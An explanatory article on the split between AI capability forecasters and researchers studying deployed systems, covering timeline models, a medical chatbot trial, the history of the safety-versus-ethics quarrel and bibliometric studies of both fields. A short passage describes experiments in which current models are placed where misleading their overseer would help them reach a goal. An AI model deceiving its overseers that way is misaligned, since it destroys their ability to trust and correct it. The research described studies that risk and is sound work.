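# Forecasting future AI or studying today's models: the division in AI research

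## What divides forecasters of AI from researchers who study deployed systems?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly study what future systems will be able to do, and when, which is called capability forecasting. Researchers of deployed systems study how the AI systems now in use behave and affect people, for example whether a hiring tool discriminates or a chatbot gives sound medical advice. The two groups tend to rely on different evidence and to disagree about which problems deserve attention first, though many projects involve both kinds of research.

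A model is a trained AI system, such as the one that produces a chatbot's replies, and a large language model (LLM) is a model trained mostly on text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A deployed model is one that people outside its developer can use. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, whether or not it is deployed. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI speeds up research at the AI company Anthropic. The speed-up came from models that Anthropic had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, warned that companies increasingly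 use their strongest models in-house for months before release and may never release some of them, as Inc. Russia reported. Researchers who can study only released models are therefore studying the frontier models of some months ago.

### Two research questions

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimates when AI will automate AI research. His model centres on *f*, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. He assumes that AI finishes those tasks so quickly that only the remaining human share takes time, which multiplies the productivity of human labour by 1/(1 − *f*). Kwa guessed that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a multiplier between 1.33 and 2. At *f* = 0.99, the multiplier would be 100. Faster research makes AI software more efficient, and better software and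 more computing power together raise *f*, which speeds up research again. Kwa ran the model repeatedly, drawing values for eight parameters from ranges he found plausible, and got a median date in 2032 for 99% automation. The date depends most on how fast further software improvements get harder to find and on how readily extra capability leads to more automation.

Kwa calls the ranges "basically educated guesses" and says the whole exercise took him about 15 hours. He doubts that anyone can test the equations on past data, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

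Such estimates also change quickly. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had put the chance that it would arrive before 2029 at 50%. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced their forecasts more than any other source. Outsiders cannot fully check that assessment because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

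In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK to test whether a chatbot's medical advice helps the person who asks for it. For each of ten everyday scenarios, three doctors agreed on the right course of action, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for help or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

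Given the scenarios directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. LLM users and the control group did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Part of the explanation is that participants left out some of the information the LLM needed, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely.

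The trial also has limits. Its participants imagined being ill, and between August and October 2024 they used models that developers had long since replaced when the results came out in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but find it unclear whether real users would benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* gets closer to practice, with a primary analysis of 9,347 patient encounters in which clinical officers worked with or without an LLM's support.

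Forecasters and researchers who study deployed systems use different methods because they study different things. Kwa has to extrapolate because nobody can run a trial on a model that does not exist, and nobody will be able to check his predicted date for years. Bean and colleagues report what they observed, and another team could repeat their study, but they cannot predict from observation alone how the next model will perform.

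Both groups address policymakers. Bean and colleagues ask developers, policymakers and regulators to consider testing with human users before any deployment in healthcare. Lifland and colleagues also want governments to act, but on development itself, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the website of his organisation, the AI Futures Project.

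### What a timeline is a timeline to

A timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over when a given AI capability will arrive. People usually quote the median. The AI commentator Zvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that different people have different milestones in mind when they do so.

The most familiar milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. The Indian Express describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition well before the second, so two people might give different dates for AGI while expecting the same future.

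Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone, defined as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Whether it has arrived depends on both what AI can do and how firms, governments and ordinary people use it.

Some timelines also depend on a condition that people leave out when they quote the dates. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assume that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, so it is a mistake to read them as plain predictions.

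### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

An older way of describing the division sorts research into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels conflate several distinctions. One of their examples is a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The guide defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is much more advanced. An issue could easily meet both definitions, as online disinformation plausibly does.

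Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to study issues that researchers understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study impacts of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

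Each dimension is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, and either could be what someone means by "long-term". Certainty and extremity have more to do with why a researcher picks a topic. The dimensions are also not fully independent, since someone who wants to work on the largest possible impacts may have to accept more speculation.

The paper's most useful distinction is between capabilities and impacts, because society may feel the effects of AI long after the AI becomes capable of causing them. Some effects may outlast the system that caused them. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for example, whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Benefits may also lag behind abilities. In 2024, the LLMs in the medical trial could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, but the people using them did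 not benefit.

Events since 2020 have strengthened the case. In the literature Prunkl and Whittlestone surveyed, "much more advanced AI" and "far into the future" meant nearly the same thing. If Lifland and colleagues are roughly right, some of the capabilities that used to define the long term are about a year away, and a "long-term" researcher has a shorter deadline than many "near-term" ones.

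This kind of confusion has muddled real debates. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed such AI was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the dispute as really about how important and tractable it is to work on the risk today, which a survey about dates cannot settle.

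Forecasters and researchers who study deployed systems disagree about more than when advanced AI will arrive. They also disagree about whether early work can achieve anything. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody could do so productively. Another disagreement is moral. Someone who thinks the worst-off come first has a reason to study AI and social justice whatever the pace of progress. Beliefs about pace still matter, because preparing for advanced AI looks far more urgent to a person who expects rapid or sudden progress than to one who expects decades of gradual change.

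The two labels also leave out work that falls between them. An essay from the University of Cambridge, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, argues for studying the next 5 to 15 years. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict before it matures and often too late to change by the time they are plain. Research on present harms tends to come after the harm has happened, while research on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions now. Whether a "sweet spot" lies between them is less clear than the essay suggests, because 5 to 15 years counts as the medium term only if AI progress is fairly slow.

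### Sorting six kinds of work

The four dimensions are easier to judge when applied to cases. The placements below are rough, and some depend on contested assumptions about AI.

| Kind of work | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of AI abilities next year | Slightly beyond today's | Soon | Moderate; checkable within a year | Any size |
| Forecast for 2050 | Possibly far beyond today's | Decades away | Low | Often very large |
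| Experiment on deception in a current model | Today's | Mostly later | High for the behaviour, low for its implications | Potentially extreme |
| Audit of a deployed system for bias | Today's | Now | High | Any size |
| Study of AI and jobs | Today's, sometimes later | Now to many years ahead | Mixed | Potentially large |
| Study of institutions that will outlast today's models | Any | Decades | Low to moderate | Potentially large |

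The 2050 forecast and the bias audit are easy to classify. People tend to picture work like this when they imagine two camps, which may be why the picture persists. But the audit is easy to classify only while the question is whom the system treats unfairly today. If researchers ask what ten years of such decisions do to a neighbourhood, the work moves along the impacts dimension even though the technology is the same.

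Deception experiments belong to both kinds of research. Researchers place a current model in a situation where misleading its overseer would help it complete an assigned goal, and record what it does. This gives direct evidence about that model, but researchers usually run these experiments because they are concerned about later models that could deceive more competently and do more damage.

A forecast for next year is also hard to classify, because it is little more than a reading of present trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, shows how close forecasting can be to observation. In January 2026 the blogger used measurements of the models then available to predict that year's AI progress, and within weeks judged the predictions about software engineering much too conservative.

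Research on jobs falls on both sides of the divide, depending on its data. Payroll records describe what has already happened, while an estimate of which occupations AI could take over is partly a capability forecast. Researchers who study institutions hardly need a view about capabilities. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) gives both groups a reason to care about work on institutions, since problems with present AI can leave a society more vulnerable to the dangers of later systems, and policy made now may last longer than people assume.

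### Why this is not the division between AI safety and AI ethics

The division between forecasters and researchers who study deployed systems partly matches the one between AI safety and AI ethics. The safety community focuses on keeping capable systems under control, and the ethics community on fairness, accountability and present harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between focusing on extreme problems and focusing on well-understood ones is perhaps a central driver of the near-term/long-term divide. The same tension helps to separate safety from ethics.

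Forecasters and researchers who study deployed systems differ in which systems they are trying to describe. This division is separate from the one between AI safety and AI ethics, which is about which harms matter most and what to do about them. A great deal of safety research, including the deception experiment, consists of experiments on current models, and an ethicist who asks what today's algorithms will have done to inequality by 2050 is still an ethicist.

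METR, a safety organisation, does both kinds of work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers both its studies of how AI tools affect software developers' productivity and Kwa's forecast. A week after that forecast, METR published Amy Deng's analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code, a deployed programming tool. Kwa lists such transcripts, along with randomised trials and staff reports, as ways to estimate *f*.

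Forecasts can depend heavily on such measurements. Lifland and colleagues' August update uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Their simplest method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches the threshold at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo estimates present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the threshold at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

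However, estimates of present uplift range from 1.04, the low end of a METR study that METR thinks is biased downward, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The same arithmetic gives about 44 months with an uplift of 1.04 and about 13 months with an uplift of 4, so a disagreement about how much AI helps programmers now can make forecasts differ by more than two years.

Critics of the forecasts also use present evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI handles much shorter stretches of it than influential forecasts imply. He disagrees with the forecasters largely about which measurements of current AI to extrapolate from.

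## How did the division arise?

Early AI researchers expected to build machines that could think as well as people. The division began when they failed, and most of the field turned to narrower problems and grew wary of talk about the distant future. Researchers argued openly about the division in the mid-2010s and again in 2023, both times after AI systems had suddenly improved. Since 2025, politicians and voters have joined in, and the argument now has more than two sides.

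### The retreat to narrow AI

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces both sides to the field's early history. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines would soon think at a human level. In 1965 Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine. He called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

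The early predictions failed, and the field entered a quieter period known as an AI winter. Most researchers gave up on general intelligence and built systems for single tasks. According to Baum, "mainstream AI" came to mean doing this narrow work and rejecting speculation about human-level machines. The motive was partly professional. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote in 2010 that colleagues avoided advanced AI for fear of losing "our respectability".

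Baum uses "futurists" for people who want attention to go to radically transformative future AI, and "presentists" for people who want it to go to existing and near-term AI. These groups differ somewhat from forecasters and researchers of deployed systems. Many presentists were building narrow AI and thought other people should deal with its effects on society, while some futurists wanted to build general AI rather than predict its arrival. Baum relied on reading and personal contact with both factions rather than a survey, so his account cannot show how many researchers belonged to each.

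### The quarrel revives, 2014–2018

In Baum's account, two developments brought the factions into open conflict. One was the success of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It gave presentists real products to study, from medical diagnosis to self-driving cars, and made the futurists' predictions seem less far-fetched. The other was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might take control of the world. The book's sober tone and the public support of celebrities such as Elon Musk led people to take the idea seriously.

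At first, people on both sides signed the same document. More than 70 researchers called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial" in an open letter, dated 11 January 2015 in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The full text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research to ensure that increasingly capable systems do what people want. It never mentions superintelligence or extinction, which probably helps explain the range of people who signed. They included Bostrom, but also Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who disputed Bostrom's warnings in print the following year. Even so, some critics called the accompanying research agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark "vigorously contest"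 in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

That spring the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi attacked the whole subject in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He used "Singularitarians" for people who believe that superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that it could dominate humanity, and that people alive now must prevent this. Floridi thought they confused what is possible with what is likely. It is logically possible that someone will build a superintelligence, but it is also logically possible that an unknown relative has just left you $10 million. He also objected to their use of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because growth that looks exponential at first may later level off.

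Floridi called the worry "irresponsibly distracting" in a world with famine, poverty and environmental disasters. He was also impatient with "AItheists", who hold that computers can never think and conclude that there is nothing to discuss. He argued that the serious risk was people misusing ordinary digital technology.

Much of this depends on superintelligence being wildly implausible. If it is only unlikely, a futurist can answer that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention. Floridi was so confident that he promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a Turing-test competition before July 2018. No program did, but five years after the deadline the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Associated Press, in a report carried by TRT World, that the latest language models already passed the Turing test, at least on the surface.

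In 2016, Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called the "hand-wringing" over superintelligence a distraction from discrimination built into machine-learning systems. Her New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, compared superintelligence with harm AI was already doing, whereas Floridi had compared it with evils that mostly had nothing to do with AI. One of her examples was racial bias in software that assessed criminals in the United States, which ProPublica had investigated. She also wrote that the people voicing the most concern about superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom an intelligent machine might be the biggest threat, while people who already faced bias had more immediate threats to worry about.

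Evidence for Crawford's side was growing. In *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (New York Times, 2018), the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini described how face-detection software had failed to find her face when she was a student. She finished one assignment by using her white roommate's face, and later wore a white mask so that another system would detect her. Anyone with the software could check such a failure, unlike claims about superintelligence, which nobody could check.

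In October 2016, Crawford and Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting from the problems of existing systems. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that summer. According to a report that Baum quotes, many speakers at the White House's AI events that year stressed short-term concerns more than general AI, so policymakers were already paying attention to present problems.

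Some people thought the quarrel unnecessary. In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) pointed out that a drone that kills civilians while hunting terrorists and a stock-trading superintelligence that attacks people would both do damage as a side effect of pursuing the goals their designers gave them. He argued that research on avoiding side effects could help with both. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, said much the same about his own 2016 paper on safety problems and reported that both factions had praised it.

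### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the extinction statement, 2020–2023

The next break happened inside Google, where Timnit Gebru co-led the Ethical AI team. Gebru wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with her co-lead Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others. A "stochastic parrot" is a language model that strings words together according to how often they occur together in its training text, without understanding their meaning. The paper warned about the energy that large models use, the prejudices they absorb from unfiltered web text, and readers who mistake fluent output for understanding. It urged developers to consider these problems before building larger models, and to choose and document training data carefully.

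Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the paper (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026). She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later. People often treat the paper as a founding text of research on present harm, but it was partly a warning about what was coming, since companies had not yet sold large language models widely when Gebru and her colleagues wrote it.

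OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, organised the letter, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, and Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed.

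The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of AI's dangers. Within days, its authors published a reply objecting to how the letter had used their work. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media, but thought talk of powerful "digital minds" hid companies' responsibility for exploiting workers and copying data. They asked for laws that would require companies to disclose when media is synthetic, document their training data and models, and answer for what their products do. These laws would regulate how companies built and sold any model, including those already on the market, whereas the letter's signatories wanted to limit how capable the next models would be.

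In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make these models possible, left Google and warned that machines might outsmart people and eliminate them. Mitchell criticised him to the Associated Press for spending a decade in a position of power at Google without speaking out, even after Gebru's departure. She said it was "a privilege" to skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". Hinton said he had no regrets, because until very recently he had thought the danger was a long way off.

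On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and this time so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no policy proposals, which made it much easier for a company to sign than a call for a pause.

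The meaning of "AI safety" had been shifting for years. *Doomsday to Utopia*, ITPro Today's 2023 guide to the factions, says the phrase used to refer to practical problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. But in January 2015, CSER was already calling Bostrom an AI safety researcher.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, took some account of its critics. In October 2023 it and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter proposing three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

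### Intellectual and institutional causes

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Baum reports that AI researchers tend to regard claims about distant AI as speculative and untestable, and therefore outside normal science. Futurists accept the uncertainty but think a problem may be too dangerous to leave until the evidence is good.

Baum traces both sides of the moral disagreement to a principle of equality. Someone who thinks all lives count equally has a reason to oppose racial bias in sentencing. The same person may conclude that future lives count too, that there could be vastly more of them, and that preventing even an unlikely catastrophe therefore matters more than correcting the bias. That conclusion also assumes that work done now would make the catastrophe less likely, and a presentist can care about future people and still reject that assumption.

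Institutions reinforced the division. The "long-term" view attracted a disproportionate number of philosophers and cosmologists, while most computer scientists had built careers on systems they could test. The two groups' funding also differed. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, and Baum notes that scientists often treat the second as less important. Work on superintelligence fit that system poorly, and private donors funded it instead. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the conference that led to the 2015 letter, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. Days after the letter came out, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, as the institute announced in the *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015). Crawford complained in an op-ed that warnings about superintelligence had "attracted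 millions of dollars".

Private money also reaches people who describe the debate. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety.

It is hard to say how much each cause matters, but comparing Hinton, Bengio and LeCun helps. They shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and all three signed the 2015 letter. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning of catastrophe, while LeCun has spent years dismissing the danger as overblown. Discipline cannot explain their disagreement, because they share one. Working for a technology company cannot explain it either, because Hinton and LeCun both did and Bengio did not. Hinton says his view shifted because he changed his mind about how well the models could reason.

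Researchers' experiences with their employers better explain why the argument became so bitter. Mitchell's complaint against Hinton is about who spoke up at Google and who lost a job there, so it would stand even if the two agreed about every risk.

The pattern also appears outside AI. Baum cites a 2007 study of nanotechnology in which most researchers wanted attention and funding to go to existing and near-term work rather than to possible transformative uses. Chatbots and the extinction statement were not factors there, which suggests that competition for money and respectability can produce such a division without them.

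### More than two sides since 2025

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) already described three factions: people worried about the far future, people alarmed by present problems, and people concerned with competitiveness and national security. A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, explains that the debate among doomers, realists and boosters is hard to follow because on most issues two of the camps side against the third. Doomers and realists agree that AI is dangerous, realists and boosters agree that extinction is not a pressing worry, and doomers and boosters agree that AGI may be only a few years away.

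The realists' position has since changed, and two prominent critics of present-day AI have begun to argue with forecasters about the future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made their names exposing dubious AI products already in use. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which described a slower future for AI than scenarios such as *AI 2027*, co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced that they would now concentrate on AI's medium-term future. Narayanan has since told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them, though he expects AI's large effects to take decades.

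The futurists' demands grew, too. The Future of Life Institute had asked for research in a 2015 letter and for a six-month pause in 2023. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. About 134,000 people have signed the statement, compared with about 11,000 for the 2015 letter. The institute's 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration adds concerns similar to Crawford's, such as unaccountable power.

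In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and several company leaders called for slower development. A Texas Public Radio guide from that month lists accelerationists and the "tech right", who oppose restrictions, and a populist right worried about jobs and child safety. It separately lists "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethicists and people who see AI as a normal technology. The categories overlap. According to the guide, safetyists and effective altruists differ mainly in that safetyists do research and campaign, while effective altruists provide the money.

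Old political loyalties did not reliably predict people's positions on AI. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both demanded restrictions on AI at the same conference. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and a complete end to China's access to US AI technology.

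Other accounts from the same month sort people by how fast they think AI should advance. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, for example, describes three groups: those who want to slow down, those racing ahead, and those in between or changing their minds. A researcher who studies biased hiring software has no obvious place on that scale.

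Gebru has not changed her view. In an October interview with Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she accused AI companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning that they want rules written to suit themselves instead of liability under existing law. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports her complaint that politicians now legislate based on company press releases. Accelerationists also say that warnings of doom help companies use regulation to crush rivals, but they oppose regulation in general, while Gebru wants existing law enforced against companies.

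By November the forecasts had reached Congress. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Sceptics continued to raise the older objection that doomsday talk draws attention away from immediate harms. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presents this objection alongside a researcher's warning of catastrophe.

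Safety advocates also disagreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, a newsletter published after the US midterm elections, describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more cited issues such as the cost of living. Voters were clearest about data centres, which they opposed or restricted in 44 of the 45 local and state ballots with complete counts. Campaigners there had talked mainly about noise, electricity bills and the environment.

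## How separate are the two groups in practice?

Published papers are a better guide to how most researchers work than public arguments, which attract the people who disagree most. Papers also record who worked together and on what. Two recent studies of these records compare AI safety with AI ethics, a division that only partly matches the one between forecasters and researchers of deployed systems. A third compares research done before and after a model's release. All three find a separation, but some of the most striking figures make it look larger than it is.

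### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. The researchers listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one term.

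Searching by keyword alone returned too many irrelevant papers. In a trial run, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety terms and 56% for the ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and judge whether the paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. The model agreed with each of two human annotators more than 90% of the time. The screening left 6,442 papers.

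The language model was used only to filter the papers, and keywords determined their labels. A paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety terms. A score of 1 makes it "pure" safety, 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything in between makes it mixed. By this count, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and 609 were mixed. Each author's label was calculated the same way from all their papers together.

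The study's main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that stay within one group. Suppose ten pairs of researchers have written together. In five pairs both work on safety, in three both work on ethics, and the other two pairs have one researcher from each field. Eight of the ten pairs stay within a field, so homophily is 80%. The rates for the separate fields are lower because the two mixed pairs count against both. Of the seven pairs that include a safety researcher, five are within safety (71%), and of the five that include an ethics researcher, three are within ethics (60%).

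Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If these authors had chosen their co-authors at random, the overall figure would have been about 51%, so they seem to strongly prefer working with people in their own field.

### How much of the separation comes from the labels

Of those 4,564 authors, 51% are mixed, meaning that their papers matched terms from both lists. So many authors can be mixed in such a divided group partly because a single stray term is enough to count, and every further paper is another chance to match one. Only about 9% of authors with just one paper are mixed.

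The other reason is how Roytburg and Miller counted the mixed authors, which they do not explain. They cannot have left them out, because homophily would then have been 100%. Pure authors are those whose papers matched only safety terms or only ethics terms. Every paper in the collection matched at least one term, so a paper written jointly by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have made at least one of them mixed.

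The 83.1% therefore most likely comes from assigning each mixed author to the field he or she leaned towards. The three percentages also exactly fit a count with only two groups. If mixed authors were assigned this way, many of the collaborations "within safety" involve somebody who has also used the vocabulary of ethics, and Roytburg and Miller go too far in describing them as links between people "exclusively focused" on one field.

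Labelling authors by their papers also creates some separation, because co-authors share papers. If two people have written two papers each, including one together, half of the evidence about each of them is the same. They will tend to get the same label even if their other interests differ. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but that test cannot detect this problem, because shuffling breaks the connection between a label and the papers it is based on.

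Comparing papers instead of people avoids much of the difficulty, because two different papers get their labels separately. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that had an author in common, homophily was 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Of the links involving a safety paper, 46.5% led to another safety paper. A few prolific authors create many of these links, so the 71.2% figure does not describe a typical researcher, but it is probably a fairer estimate of the separation than 83.1%.

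The study's other main result is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the underlying result concerns authors. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each pair of a safety author and an ethics author. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains, which the researchers take as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers.

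But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration arises because some people have many co-authors, and it would appear between almost any two groups in the same network. The claim that the connections are unusually fragile has the same weakness. With the 200 best-connected authors removed, the top 5% of the remaining authors appeared on 50.8% of the chains, compared with 47.5% in the shuffled network.

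The lengths of the chains suggest that safety researchers form a fairly dense community, that ethics researchers are more scattered, and that the two fields have fewer links between them than chance would create. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers can reach each other, compared with 15% of pairs of ethics researchers. The figure for mixed pairs is 16.9%, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be able to reach a given safety researcher than a given ethics researcher. If the field labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of mixed pairs would be within five steps.

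All of this is only indirect evidence about forecasters, because hardly any of the safety terms concern prediction. The closest are "discontinuous progress" and "emergent capabilities". Many more describe things that people study in existing models, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The data also exclude journals and anything published only online, so they miss medical trials in journals and the timelines that METR and the AI Futures Project put on their websites.

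The evidence about the forecasters' social world is more anecdotal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the nonprofits mainly concerned with existential risk as a small world whose premises other people hotly dispute. Some well-known forecasters belong to it, so it is plausible that forecasters are more isolated than the average safety researcher, but nobody could measure the difference from conference papers.

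### What the two fields write about

People can work apart and still study the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are everything published at two conferences since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so the safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Papers are classified by source instead of by keywords, so any difference in vocabulary between the fields is a finding rather than an assumption.

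The ethics and safety papers differ greatly in vocabulary and subject. Words for racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and recourse (the ability to challenge or change an automated decision) appear only in the ethics papers, while words for catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and errors on data unlike a model's training data appear only in the safety papers. Ethics researchers pay much more attention to AI's current and near-term effects on work and the environment, and only safety researchers try to imagine the world after AGI. On these subjects, the division between safety and ethics closely matches the one between future and deployed systems.

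Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also read the titles and abstracts and labeled each paper with up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy. Many problems appeared in both fields, but researchers in each field usually asked different questions about them.

| Shared problem | Usual concern in AI ethics | Usual concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose reasoning is opaque | Whether people get an explanation of a decision that they can act on | How to understand, monitor and control what happens inside the model |
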